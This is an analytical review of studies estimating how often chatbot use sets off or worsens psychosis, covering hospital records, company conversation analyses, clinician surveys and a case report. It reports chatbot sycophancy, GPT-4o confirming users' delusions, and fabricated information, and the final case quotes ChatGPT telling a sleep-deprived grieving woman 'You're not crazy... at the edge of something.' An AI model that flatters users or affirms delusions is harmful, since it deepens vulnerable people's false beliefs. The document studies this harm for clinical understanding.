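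Sheffield told Psychiatric News there was evidence that generative AI "could worsen the psychosis" of people in the early stages or at clinical high risk. People at clinical high risk have mild or brief symptoms but have not yet developed a psychotic illness. The Vanderbilt results are much more relevant to people in the early stages than to those at clinical high risk, because the team kept only patients whose primary diagnosis included psychosis.

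Sheffield says the share of first episodes is high because people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers". Someone who has lived with schizophrenia for ten years may already explain the voices or the feeling of being watched through a diagnosis or a long-held delusion, while a person in a first episode is still looking for an explanation. This fits the large number of amplifiers, since such a person would bring the first strange ideas to the chatbot and leave more certain of them. However, the reports contain no figures on what the patients asked, so the study did not test the explanation directly.

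She therefore advises clinicians to acknowledge what patients are going through, so that patients begin to turn to them and to family for an explanation instead of to AI. She also wants psychiatrists to ask patients regularly how much they use AI and what for, partly because heavy use may lead patients to talk less to other people.

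## What these records can and cannot establish

*“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) gives two conclusions from the Vanderbilt study in its headline: AI psychosis is rare, and patients in a first episode may be the most vulnerable to it. The team's preprint suggests two more, that GPT-4o made the problem worse and that chatbots worsened patients' psychosis. All four depend on what clinicians happened to ask and write down.

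### How rare AI psychosis is

The raters found AI psychosis in 28 of 215,712 mental health patients, or 0.013%. The condition could be common among these patients only if the count missed a very large number of cases. At a rate of even 1%, there would be about 2,157 cases, and nearly 99% of them would be missing from the count. Severe cases are also hard to miss, because a patient who arrives at an emergency department convinced that ChatGPT is conscious will probably mention it. Torous told the Harvard Gazette that psychiatrists generally agree that patients are not coming to hospital and saying that AI caused their illness.

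The 28 cases are only those that could be identified from the records. The patient or a relative had to mention the chatbot, the clinician had to write it down in words that matched the team's keywords, and the note had to contain enough detail for the raters to recognise harm. If, purely for illustration, the chances of these were 40%, 60% and 60%, only about 14% of cases would be counted, and 28 recorded cases would mean about 194 real ones.

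Patients may often not tell clinicians that they use chatbots. In *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use large language models, Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues (2026) write that clinicians do not yet routinely ask about AI use when a patient enters care, and that patients rarely bring it up. They describe a November 2025 survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in the US. About 19% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 63% of those had told nobody. Yet those who had asked a chatbot were more likely than the other respondents to have discussed their mental health with a doctor in the previous six months. Few of the respondents can have had psychosis, and the survey did not ask specifically about telling a doctor, so the 63% is not an estimate of how much chatbot use the Vanderbilt study missed. The survey does suggest that many patients see a clinician without mentioning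 a chatbot.

The estimated true number of cases is the recorded number divided by the recording rate, the share of true cases that are counted. The table uses assumed rates of 50% and 10%.

| Assumed recording rate | True cases | Rate among all 215,712 patients | Rate among patients with psychosis, if they were 5% of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 28 | 1 in 7,700 | 1 in 385 |
| 50% | 56 | 1 in 3,900 | 1 in 190 |
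| 10% | 280 | 1 in 770 | 1 in 39 |

The 5% in the last column is also an assumption, because the number of patients with psychosis is unknown. Many people in mental health care have conditions such as depression or anxiety and never become psychotic. Including them in the total makes the rate much smaller. Depending on the assumptions, the same 28 patients could give a rate of 1 in 7,700 or 1 in 39.

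The raters could also have wrongly counted patients whom the chatbot had not harmed, so 0.013% is not a guaranteed minimum. Undercounting is probably the larger error, though. For example, if a quarter of the 28 cases were mistakes and half of the true cases were missing, there would be 21 / 0.5 = 42 true cases.

Calculating a rate among chatbot users would require the number of patients who used chatbots, which is also unknown. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of patients seeking psychotherapy at a German university hospital, notes that hardly any estimates exist of how many patients in care use chatbots for their mental health. All 28 patients with AI psychosis had used a chatbot, and some of the 215,712 surely had not, so the rate among users must be higher than 0.013%, though it could be slightly or many times higher.

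The denominator also doesn't account for how long people used chatbots. A patient who came to Vanderbilt once in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, counts as much as one who came every month until 2026. The study can't provide a rate for the general public, because it leaves out people who became psychotic and never sought help, as well as the many chatbot users who have never needed mental health care. The 0.013% isn't comparable with the 15% in an American Psychological Association survey, which is the share of psychologists who said their patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions.

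Few outside experts seem to have commented on the study in print. The psychiatrist Iris Sommer found the number of cases surprisingly low. Poor recording may explain this, or AI psychosis may be less common than the news coverage suggested. The count makes it unlikely that a large share of Vanderbilt's mental health patients had the condition, but it is much weaker evidence of how common it was among patients with psychosis, the group clinicians worry about most.

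### First episodes and vulnerability

Among the 45 patients with recorded chatbot use, the raters judged that it had harmed 17 of the 20 in a first episode (85%) but only 11 of the other 25 (44%). This difference supports the idea that people in a first episode are more vulnerable, because all the patients compared had used chatbots.

However, clinicians probably learn more about a patient's life during a first episode. They need to find out why someone they have never met has suddenly become ill, so they ask about drugs, sleep, stress and recent changes, and they often question relatives. A routine appointment ten years later may cover only symptoms and medication. If clinicians recorded 60% of harmful chatbot use in first episodes but only 15% in later ones, the 17 first-episode cases would represent about 28 real ones, and the 11 others about 73. The share of first episodes would then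 fall from 61% to 28%, about the same as in the group with AI-related delusional content.

The neutral use group offers a partial check on this. Fuller questions should also reveal harmless chatbot use and so add more first-episode patients to that group, but only three of its 17 patients were in their first episode. The check works only if clinicians record harmless use as thoroughly as harmful use, which is doubtful. Harmless uses, such as asking for recipes, are more likely to come up and be recorded when a psychologist has seen the same patient for years, so the group could contain mostly long-term patients for that reason alone.

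Patients with AI-related delusional content are a better comparison in this respect, because a delusion is a symptom that clinicians should record at any stage of an illness. But some of them could be in the wrong group, because a patient whose delusions grew in conversations with ChatGPT would appear to have only a delusion about AI if the clinician did not ask about chatbot use. Twenty of the 28 patients in the delusional content group were in a later episode. If better questions had revealed harmful chatbot use in two of those 20, and the raters had moved them to the AI psychosis group, the p-value for the difference in first episodes would have risen from 0.03 to about 0.06.

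Age could also make the comparison misleading. The patients with AI psychosis were younger, and young people may use chatbots more for personal problems. Gavin's *AI and psychosis*, a University of Michigan article, cites figures from the research organisation RAND showing that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice. It also describes these as the peak years for the onset of psychosis.

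One group can make up most of the harmed patients because more of its members use chatbots, even if every user faces the same risk. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients in a first episode, 60% of whom use chatbots, and 1,000 older patients with a long illness, 20% of whom do. If chatbots harm 5% of users in each group, they will harm 30 patients in a first episode and 10 with a long illness. First episodes will then make up three quarters of the cases.

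In that example, three quarters of the unharmed users would also be in a first episode. Only 18% of the neutral users at Vanderbilt were in a first episode, so heavier use by young people does not easily explain the whole difference, unless clinicians' recording habits distorted the neutral use group. The group with AI-related delusional content provides no evidence on this point, because its patients had no recorded chatbot use. The abstract and the news reports mention no analysis that adjusts for age, and such an analysis would be imprecise with so few patients.

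The records are therefore a reason to investigate whether first-episode patients are more vulnerable, and a good reason to be careful with these patients in the meantime. But the results could have been much the same if all patients were equally vulnerable and clinicians asked more questions at the start of an illness.

### The effect of GPT-4o

Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. If the cases had been spread evenly over the search period, about 16 would have come after that date. Cases appeared about 4.6 times as often after the release as before it, and the model's sycophancy is a plausible cause of harm.

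But an even spread is a poor assumption. The search began just after ChatGPT's release, when hardly anyone had used it for long. Suppose instead that the monthly number of cases rose steadily from zero, with no change when GPT-4o appeared. Under steady growth, the share of cases that have occurred by any date is the square of the share of time that has passed. About 43.5% of the search period had passed by the release:

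0.435² × 28 ≈ 5 cases before the release, and therefore about 23 after it

The actual figures were four cases before the release and 24 after it. If growth had been steady, the chance of 24 or more cases falling after the release would be more than one in three. The calculation would give the same result for any other event in May 2024, even one unrelated to chatbots.

The assumption of steady growth from zero may also be wrong. According to a Pew Research Center survey that Kahlon and colleagues cite, the share of Americans who use AI chatbots rose from 33% in 2023 to 49% in 2026. That is an increase of about half, which would not by itself make cases 4.6 times as frequent. But people may also have spent more time with chatbots each day or confided in them more.

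Clinicians were also becoming more aware of the problem. Some at Vanderbilt knew about it before the study began, the news coverage of 2025 could have prompted others to ask patients about it, and the American Psychological Association issued a health advisory on AI that November. If the number of users grew by half and clinicians went from recording 10% of cases to 30%, the recorded rate would be 4.5 times as high even if the risk to each user stayed the same.

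The size of the increase is uncertain because there were only four earlier cases. The true rate could have risen anywhere from 1.6-fold to 18-fold. At the lower end, the growth in chatbot users would nearly account for the increase.

The Vanderbilt team may already have the data for a better test, which is to count how many patients entered the neutral use group before and after May 2024. Mentions of recipes and homework should increase as more people use chatbots and clinicians take more interest, but a flattering model should not affect them much. If harmful use rose far more steeply than neutral use, that would be a reason to suspect the chatbots themselves. The abstract and the news reports do not date the neutral cases. With 17 patients the test would be rough, but still better than assuming an even spread.

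Evidence from after OpenAI retired GPT-4o would also be useful. If new cases fell while chatbot use kept rising, the fall would be hard to explain by chatbots' popularity or clinicians' awareness. For now, the timing of the cases adds little to the other reasons for suspecting GPT-4o.

### Whether chatbots worsened the psychosis

The raters read what clinicians had written after seeing the patients, rather than just noting that the patients had psychosis and used chatbots. They did not automatically blame the chatbot, since they put 17 chatbot users in the neutral group. Some notes may have described in detail how a belief grew stronger over weeks of conversation. Many clinicians would find such an account persuasive, especially since a chatbot's tendency to agree is an obvious explanation.

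The same account could describe reverse causation, in which the developing psychosis leads to heavy chatbot use. For example, a woman might begin to fall ill in March. She sleeps badly, avoids her friends and feels that ordinary events have hidden meanings. Awake at night with nobody to talk to, she starts asking ChatGPT what they mean. By May she has a fixed delusion, and her family takes her to hospital. The clinician writes, accurately, that she became psychotic after two months of nightly conversations with ChatGPT, but could have written the same note if the conversations had made her ill.

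Heavy chatbot use before a delusion does not establish that the use caused it. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on how the risks of chatbot use develop over time, describes compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people as harms that may come before a marked crisis. But poor sleep and withdrawal are also common early signs of psychosis. A clinician would need to know whether the heavy use began before those signs, and the patient may not remember.

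The illness and the chatbot could also make each other worse. Sarma told UCSF Magazine that a chatbot might make an episode more severe, or bring it on sooner, in someone who would have had one anyway. He thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability, though he says nobody knows for certain. If the woman became psychotic in May with ChatGPT but would have become psychotic in August without it, then ChatGPT harmed her without being the original cause. Her record could not show this, because it cannot include what would have happened without ChatGPT.

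Torous adds that staying up all night and withdrawing from other people can push someone with a genetic predisposition into psychosis. In that case, an online game might have had the same effect. A limit on use at night might help a person whose main problem was lack of sleep, but a less sycophantic model would not.

A patient's deterioration may also have several possible causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose clinicians saw the chatbot as one of several factors affecting the patient's behaviour, engagement with treatment and mental state, but not as the primary cause. A rater assigning such a patient to a group must decide how much of the deterioration to attribute to the chatbot.

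The records also lack the conversations. The raters were usually reading a clinician's account of what a patient said the chatbot had written. If a patient with psychosis says that ChatGPT confirmed a conspiracy, it may have done so, or the patient may have found that meaning in a reply about train times, just as some patients hear secret messages in television broadcasts. Researchers have begun to collect chat logs so that they can see what the chatbot wrote.

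Even with good notes, the rating system would still be a problem because nobody has validated it. To validate it, researchers could recruit patients who agreed to share their chat logs, have experienced clinicians interview them and read the logs, and then check whether raters who saw only the medical notes reached the same conclusions. Agreement between raters would not be enough, because all three could wrongly conclude from the note about the woman that ChatGPT had made her ill.

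The raters presumably knew what the study was about, which could have made them more likely to see harm in an ambiguous note. The finding that chatbots usually acted as amplifiers is partly a result of how AI psychosis was defined, because the raters had already excluded patients whose chatbot use seemed harmless.

Psychiatric News also lists the study's use of a single site as a limitation. Vanderbilt has a specialist like Sheffield on staff, so it may see more of these patients than other hospitals do and recognise them more readily. A hospital where nobody was interested in chatbots might have found fewer cases among similar patients. Note-taking also differs between hospitals, and the results of a keyword search depend heavily on what staff write down.

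The raters formed the AI psychosis and neutral use groups by deciding which patients chatbots had harmed. Comparing the groups is useful for describing the patients, but it can't test whether those decisions were right.

Testing for harm would require comparing heavy chatbot users with other patients who were similar at the start. Researchers could, for example, follow people at clinical high risk of psychosis, record their chatbot use before any of them became ill, and see who developed psychosis and how severe it was. Heavy users might still differ from the rest in loneliness or sleep, so the researchers would have to measure those too. Kahlon and colleagues call for studies that follow patients forward in this way.

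### Asking patients about chatbot use

Clinicians do not need proof of causation before they ask about chatbots, and Sheffield is one of several experts who advise them to ask regularly. Saba and Weeks made a similar recommendation in *Patients use AI-clinicians should ask how* (*JAMA Psychiatry*, 2026), a few months before the Vanderbilt study appeared. They want clinicians to ask about AI as they ask about sleep, diet, exercise and alcohol, according to Michigan Public's *'How are you using AI?'* (2026).

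Shaddy Saba, who teaches social work at New York University, suggests that therapists first mention that many people now use tools such as ChatGPT for emotional support, then ask whether the patient has tried it and, if so, what helped and what caused problems. He warns against any hint of judgement, because patients who feel judged will not want to continue. He would also like patients to bring their chatbot conversations to therapy. Tom Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, points out that people often tell chatbots things they are afraid to tell another person, such as suicidal thoughts.

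Hudon, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*, organise the interview around five subjects, whose initials form the name:

- **AI use:** how much the patient uses AI, and in what way
- **Why:** the needs or motives behind the use
- **Attachment:** what the relationship with the chatbot means to the patient emotionally
- **Reality and risk:** whether the conversations affect beliefs, judgement, treatment decisions or safety
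- **Effect on functioning:** the consequences for daily life, relationships and recovery

They designed the framework for teaching and have not validated it as a screening test. Sarma's group at the University of California, San Francisco, is developing a questionnaire. It borrows warning signs from gambling disorder, such as hiding the habit or failing to stop, and adds signs specific to chatbots, such as believing the chatbot over human experts or preferring its company to that of family and friends. The report on substance-induced psychosis also recommends asking which models the patient uses. The Anxiety and Depression Association of America (ADAA) describes another practical guide, produced by a group of clinicians, which begins with the "dose", or amount of use.

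Some clinicians already ask their patients about chatbots. Stephan Taylor, who chairs the psychiatry department at Michigan Medicine, told Gavin that he now asks his patients with psychosis about them, although he had not yet treated anyone whose psychosis a chatbot had triggered. epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026) advises clinicians to watch for dependency and reinforced distorted thinking. The American Psychological Association guide it summarises tells patients to limit their use so that it does not replace sleep, work or time with other people. These recommendations rest on expert opinion. Nobody has yet shown that asking about chatbots improves patients' health, though asking takes little time.

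Routine questions would also produce much better records. If clinicians asked every patient about chatbot use and recorded the answer even when it was "no", researchers would know how many patients used chatbots and could calculate a rate among them. Asking at later appointments as well as first ones would reduce the difference in recording between first and later episodes. Recording which model a patient used would help test the suspicion about GPT-4o. If a patient had described ordinary chatbot use while well, a clinician could see whether the use or the symptoms increased first.

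Hudon and colleagues would let clinicians adjust how detailed the questions are to suit the patient and the time available. This is sensible in a busy clinic, but if clinicians ask only the patients they are worried about, they will still record harmful use more often than harmless use. A clinic could avoid this by asking everyone two or three short questions and giving the full interview only to patients whose answers raise concern. The number of recorded cases would then probably jump, because clinicians would hear about use that patients had never mentioned.

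## Other counts of how often this happens

The Vanderbilt rate of 0.013% comes from one American medical centre. Researchers in Denmark had already searched psychiatric records in much the same way. AI companies, journalists and a blogger have made their own counts from conversations, interviews and surveys.

### The Danish patient records

The study closest in design, by Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard, was published in *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica*. Østergaard had first raised the possibility of chatbot-related psychosis in 2023. The researchers used the records of the Psychiatric Services of the Central Denmark Region, which provide inpatient, outpatient and emergency care in an area of about 1.4 million people. According to Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, a report for the news site PsyPost, the records held more than ten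 million notes on nearly 54,000 patients from September 2022 to June 2025.

The team searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings. They had asked ChatGPT how people most often mistype its name, and its answers included "ChatGBT" and "ChatJPT". The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen read the notes independently and discussed any disagreements until they agreed.

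The team judged that chatbot use had potentially harmed 38 patients. In 11 of these cases, the patient's delusions had worsened. Six involved suicidal thoughts or questions about methods of self-injury, and five patients with eating disorders had used chatbots to fixate on counting calories. A few others had worse episodes of mania, or used a chatbot compulsively to relieve obsessive thoughts. They also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness, and 20 who had used them for practical tasks.

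The 11 patients with worsened delusions are the best match for the Vanderbilt group. They were about 1 in 4,900 of the Danish patients, compared with 1 in 7,700 at Vanderbilt. With so few cases, chance could easily explain the difference. If the true rates were equal, at least 11 of the combined 39 cases would come from Denmark about one time in seven.

The gap is wider when the rates are calculated per month. ChatGPT was available for about 31 months of the Danish period and 40 months of the Vanderbilt one, so the Danish monthly rate was about twice as high. The Danish patients may also have been more seriously ill on average, because they had all reached a specialist psychiatric service, whereas Vanderbilt counted everyone who had received mental health care. The summaries of the Danish study do not give the number of patients with psychosis.

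The Danish search was probably narrower than Vanderbilt's because it did not include "AI". Only 15 of the 28 Vanderbilt cases matched the keyword "ChatGPT", and the Danish terms could have missed many of the other 13. A broader search in Denmark might have found more than 11 patients.

In the Danish study, 27 of the 38 harmed patients (71%) had a problem other than worsened delusions. The Vanderbilt study would have excluded most of them because it required a primary diagnosis that included psychosis. Its 0.013% figure therefore does not measure how often chatbots harm psychiatric patients in general.

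Only about one in 430 Danish patients had a note that mentioned a chatbot, so the notes cannot show whether chatbots help more patients than they harm. No one measured whether the seemingly constructive uses improved the patients' health.

Østergaard believes that the Danish study found only "the tip of the iceberg". Aarhus University's press release, *New research*, reports a clear increase over time in notes about potentially harmful chatbot use, and Østergaard attributes part of it to greater awareness among staff. The team does not claim to have proved causation. It was testing an idea that its leader had proposed, which could have influenced the two readers' judgements.

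Few other researchers have used records to study the subject. Hudon and Pagé (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry*, analysed judicial decisions about patients with delusions. They examined whether patients whose delusions centred on AI posed a greater risk of violence or faced more restrictive decisions. Their subject is closer to Vanderbilt's group with AI-related delusional content than to its AI psychosis group. Court decisions cover only patients whose cases reach a judge, so they cannot provide a rate for psychiatric patients as a whole.

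### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in conversations

Unlike the hospital researchers, AI companies have access to the conversations themselves. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania". It found such signs in about 0.01% of messages. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the first figure into 560,000 people a week, assuming 800 million weekly users.

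To identify these conversations, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of different problems and had mental health experts review them. The guide for psychosis and mania also covers weaker signals, such as an isolated delusion. A detection system then flags conversations that seem to fit the guides. OpenAI does not give the system's error rate, but warns that it must accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases.

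False alarms can greatly inflate an estimate when the condition is rare. Suppose 100 of a million users are in a real emergency. If the system catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else, it will flag about 680 people, or 0.07% of all users, but only 80 of them will be real cases. The estimate could also be too low. If 0.2% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania and the system caught a third of them, the result would again be about 0.07%.

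OpenAI's count would not measure AI psychosis even with a perfect detector, because it included signs of illness whatever their cause. It could include a man in a manic episode who asks ChatGPT at four in the morning to plan his election campaign, even if ChatGPT urges him to sleep and call his doctor. Psychosis and mania existed long before chatbots, and some people who have them now use ChatGPT.

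The weekly figure is also hard to convert into a yearly one, because OpenAI has not published the number of users who show signs in more than one week. The yearly share would be 0.07% if the same people showed signs every week, and 52 times as high, or 3.6%, if they were different people every week. The true share is presumably somewhere in between. Becker's Behavioral Health mistakenly describes the 0.07% as a monthly figure.

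The estimate for messages is lower partly because even a person in crisis writes about other things. If the average user sends 20 messages a week, the two percentages imply about three flagged messages per flagged user (20 × 0.01 / 0.07). So a person could be counted because of a few messages, without having the long delusional conversations that appear in news stories.

OpenAI had warned that its estimates might change materially and that later measurements might not be comparable. It has since published at least two posts on mental health, neither of which updates the estimates. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gives a new total of more than 900 million weekly users. Applying the old 0.07% to that total gives 630,000 people, but this assumes that neither the users nor the way they talk to ChatGPT has changed. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive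 conversations* (May 2026) covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has searched its own conversations for ones that could give a user false beliefs about reality, a risk its researchers call "reality distortion potential". In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model graded the rest. The researchers found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 1,140. In 0.048%, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it.

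OpenAI's estimate depends on what users write, while the Anthropic grades depend largely on how the chatbot replies. If a user describes a government plot and Claude disagrees, the conversation might count under OpenAI's method but should not count as severe under Anthropic's. Anthropic's severe level also includes fabricated information, not only confirmation of delusions, so a conversation with a lawyer who has no mental health problem could count because Claude invented a court ruling.

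Sharma and colleagues compared the model's grades with human judgments and found that more than 95% were within one level. This is a generous standard on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. A model that graded every conversation "mild" would meet it for all but the severe ones, which are the ones that matter here. The screening step also dropped slightly more than a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

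The mix of topics also affects the Anthropic rate. About 40% of the conversations concerned software development, where problems were rare. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. If more programmers started using Claude, the overall rate would fall even if the rate for conversations about relationships and lifestyle stayed the same.

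### What clinicians have seen

More than 30 of the more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists in the *New York Times* interviews of January 2026 described emergencies such as psychosis or suicidal thoughts, according to *Psychiatrists Increasingly Navigating How To Treat Problems Caused By AI Chatbots*, a summary of the article. Many also described benefits, such as help with understanding a diagnosis. The interviews can't be used to estimate how many clinicians have seen such emergencies, because a clinician with a striking case has more reason to talk to a reporter. The count also doesn't show how many patients each clinician treated without any problem.

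One of the psychiatrists, who evaluates defendants at the University of California, Davis, did say how many people she had assessed. According to Becker's, she said that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of the roughly 30 people facing violent felony charges whom she had assessed in a year. That is about 7%, more than 500 times the Vanderbilt rate. But courts often ask for a psychiatric evaluation because a defendant seems to be mentally ill, so a high rate is expected in this group.

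The interviews also offer a rough check on the Vanderbilt count. After May 2024, the records contained about 12 or 13 cases of AI psychosis a year across the whole medical centre. If these include the seven patients a Vanderbilt psychologist described to the *Times*, that psychologist alone saw more than half of a typical year's cases. The psychologist's specialty may explain this, but colleagues may also have seen similar patients without recording their chatbot use.

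Surveys of clinicians are more systematic than interviews, but they have a similar problem with the denominator. In April 2026, the American Psychological Association invited more than 22,000 licensed psychologists to take a survey, and 1,242 responded, or fewer than 6%. Psychologists who had seen chatbots do harm, or who were enthusiastic about them, may have been more likely to reply. The 15% who reported distorted thinking or delusions in their patients were a share of only the psychologists whose patients used chatbots, according to PsyPost's *Psychologists warn of a sycophancy trap as patients increasingly turn to AI*. Scientific American describes this group as psychologists whose patients use AI for therapy or companionship.

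A psychologist with one affected patient counts as much in that survey as a psychologist with ten. If each psychologist in the group treated 50 patients, and each of the 15% had seen one affected patient, 0.3% of their patients would be affected. The phrase "distorted thinking" is also much broader than psychosis. It could apply to a depressed patient whose chatbot agrees that all her friends secretly dislike her.

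In January and February 2026, the Society of Digital Psychiatry asked its members whether they had treated cases in which AI had influenced a patient's beliefs or symptoms. Thirty-one of the 93 who answered said yes. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* summarises this as a third having "encountered" patients who use AI for mental health purposes, including through a close colleague. The summary differs from the question members were asked, and a patient whom AI helped could count under either wording. The result suggests that many clinicians interested in digital psychiatry have come across the subject in their work.

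### Scott Alexander's survey and other reports from the public

Many people with delusions never see a clinician, but their friends and relatives may notice. *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, a post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, uses this idea to estimate how many people develop AI psychosis in a year. Alexander asked his readers to take a survey without telling them its subject, so that people with a story to tell would not be more likely to answer. He received 4,156 responses.

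Alexander asked whether anyone close to the reader had shown signs of AI psychosis. "Close" meant the reader, family members, co-workers and the reader's 100 closest friends. He assumed that family and co-workers added another 50 people, for a total of 150 per reader:

4,156 × 150 = 623,400 people

Readers reported 77 cases among them, or about 1 in 8,000. Because chatbots had been popular for only about a year, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

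To test the method, he also asked how many people in the same circle had an identical twin or were called Michael. His results were 0.3% for twins and 1.2% for Michaels, close to the known rates of 0.4% and 1.3%. This is good evidence that 150 was a reasonable assumption, but weaker evidence for the count of AI psychosis, because a few mistakes matter much more when the condition is rare. Twenty false reports would hardly change a total of nearly 1,900 twins but would make up about a quarter of the 77 cases. Friends are also less likely to know about a person's delusions than their name.

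Sixty-six of the descriptions were clear enough for Alexander to classify. He judged that six did not involve psychosis at all, for example because the person merely treated an AI as a romantic partner. He divided the other 60 as follows:

| What the reader reported | Cases |
|---|---|
| The person already had a psychotic illness or bipolar disorder | 19 |
| The person had another major risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 |
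| The person had no known risk factor and developed odd ideas, but otherwise stayed mostly normal | 16 |
| The person had no known risk factor and became fully psychotic | 6 |

Six of 60 is 10%, so Alexander put the yearly rate of full psychosis in people with no known risk factor at 1 in 100,000. With only six cases, the share could be from about 5% to 20%, which means a rate between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 50,000. The definition behind the looser estimate is a problem because it includes the 16 people with odd ideas and the six who did not seem psychotic. Without them, the estimate falls to about 1 in 12,000.

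Alexander offers the result only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and notes that his readers are richer, better educated and more interested in AI than most people. He thinks these differences roughly cancel out, but has no data to show it. He also classified the descriptions alone. They came from friends and relatives, most of whom were presumably not clinicians.

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand accounts from people who say that chatbots harmed them or someone they know. Because the survey covers only people who chose to report a harm, it cannot show how often such harm occurs. Of the 80 affected people whose sex was known, 69% were men, compared with 68% of Vanderbilt's AI psychosis group. Their median age was 35, compared with 27.5 at Vanderbilt. ChatGPT was involved in 68% of the accounts, which may simply reflect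 its popularity.

### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

| Count | Denominator | Period | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt records | 215,712 mental health patients | December 2022 to April 2026 | Psychosis that raters judged chatbot use to have set off or worsened | 28 patients (0.013%) |
| Danish records, delusions | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients | September 2022 to June 2025 | Delusions that chatbot use appeared to have worsened | 11 patients (0.02%) |
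| Danish records, all harm | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients | September 2022 to June 2025 | Any apparent harm to mental health | 38 patients (0.07%) |
| ChatGPT users | Users active in a given week | One week; published October 2025 | Possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause | 0.07% of users |
| ChatGPT messages | All messages | Published October 2025 | Possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause | 0.01% of messages |
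| Claude conversations | 1.5 million conversations | 12 to 19 December 2025 | Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% of conversations |
| *Times* interviews | More than 100 clinicians | Published January 2026 | Emergencies such as psychosis or suicidal thoughts | More than 30 clinicians |
| US psychologists | Respondents whose patients used chatbots | Survey in April 2026 | Distorted thinking or delusions in patients | 15% of psychologists |
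| Digital psychiatry society | 93 members who answered | Survey in January and February 2026 | Patients whose beliefs or symptoms AI had influenced | 31 members (33%) |
| Alexander's survey, loose definition | An estimated 623,400 people close to readers | About a year | Signs of AI psychosis that a reader had noticed | 77 cases (about 1 in 8,000) |
| Alexander's survey, strict definition | An estimated 623,400 people close to readers | About a year | Full psychosis with no known risk factor | About 1 in 100,000 |

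The figure of 0.07% appears twice in the table, for two very different measures. In Denmark it is the share of psychiatric patients whom chatbots appeared to have harmed over nearly three years, including patients with eating disorders. For ChatGPT it is the share of users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in one week, including those whom the chatbot had not harmed. Kommersant compared the Vanderbilt result with OpenAI's estimate, but it would also be misleading to conclude from them that AI psychosis is five times as common among ChatGPT users as among Vanderbilt's patients.

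Applying Alexander's rate to the population covered by the Danish psychiatric service, about 1.4 million people, allows a fairer comparison. At his looser rate, excluding cases that did not look like psychosis, that population would have more than 110 cases a year. The Danish team found 11 in nearly three years. Many of the people counted in Alexander's survey may never have seen a psychiatrist, and Danish clinicians probably missed or did not record many cases. Chatbots were also less widely used in 2023 than when Alexander ran his survey. But his readers could have mistaken eccentric enthusiasm for psychosis, and a rate from their social circles may not apply to Denmark. The comparison is therefore consistent with a large number of unrecorded cases but does not show that they exist.

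The two record studies found similar rates of worsened delusions, 0.013% and 0.02%, even though they were done in different countries with different search terms, so they support each other. But both teams relied on what clinicians wrote down, so the rates could be similar even if they both missed most of the real cases.

In both the Vanderbilt study and Alexander's survey, most of the people affected had some earlier symptom, illness or risk factor, or did not become fully psychotic. The Vanderbilt raters judged that a chatbot had made a previously healthy person ill in three of 28 cases (11%). In Alexander's survey, six of 60 people (10%) became fully psychotic with no known risk factor. The numbers are too small for the close match between these percentages to mean much.

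## Case reports and chat logs

The Vanderbilt raters read clinicians' notes and never saw the conversations the notes described. A few psychiatrists have published cases in which they also read the patient's chat log, and a team led from Stanford University has collected almost 400,000 messages from people who say chatbots harmed them. The logs preserve the wording and order of the messages, but researchers can't use them to estimate how common such conversations are, because they obtained the logs only after something had gone wrong.

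### The woman who tried to reach her brother

Pierre and colleagues describe a 26-year-old medical professional, whom they call Ms. A. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and was taking prescribed venlafaxine (an antidepressant) and methylphenidate (a stimulant). She had never had psychosis or mania. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier.

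She began using GPT-4o after a 36-hour on-call shift left her badly short of sleep. She asked it some mundane questions, but also whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. She then spent another sleepless night with the chatbot, giving it details about him and urging it to use "magical realism energy".

ChatGPT replied that it could not replace her brother and that a "full consciousness download" of him was impossible. But it also listed traces of him online and wrote that "digital resurrection tools" were starting to appear, which she could use to make an AI talk the way he had. As she grew more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

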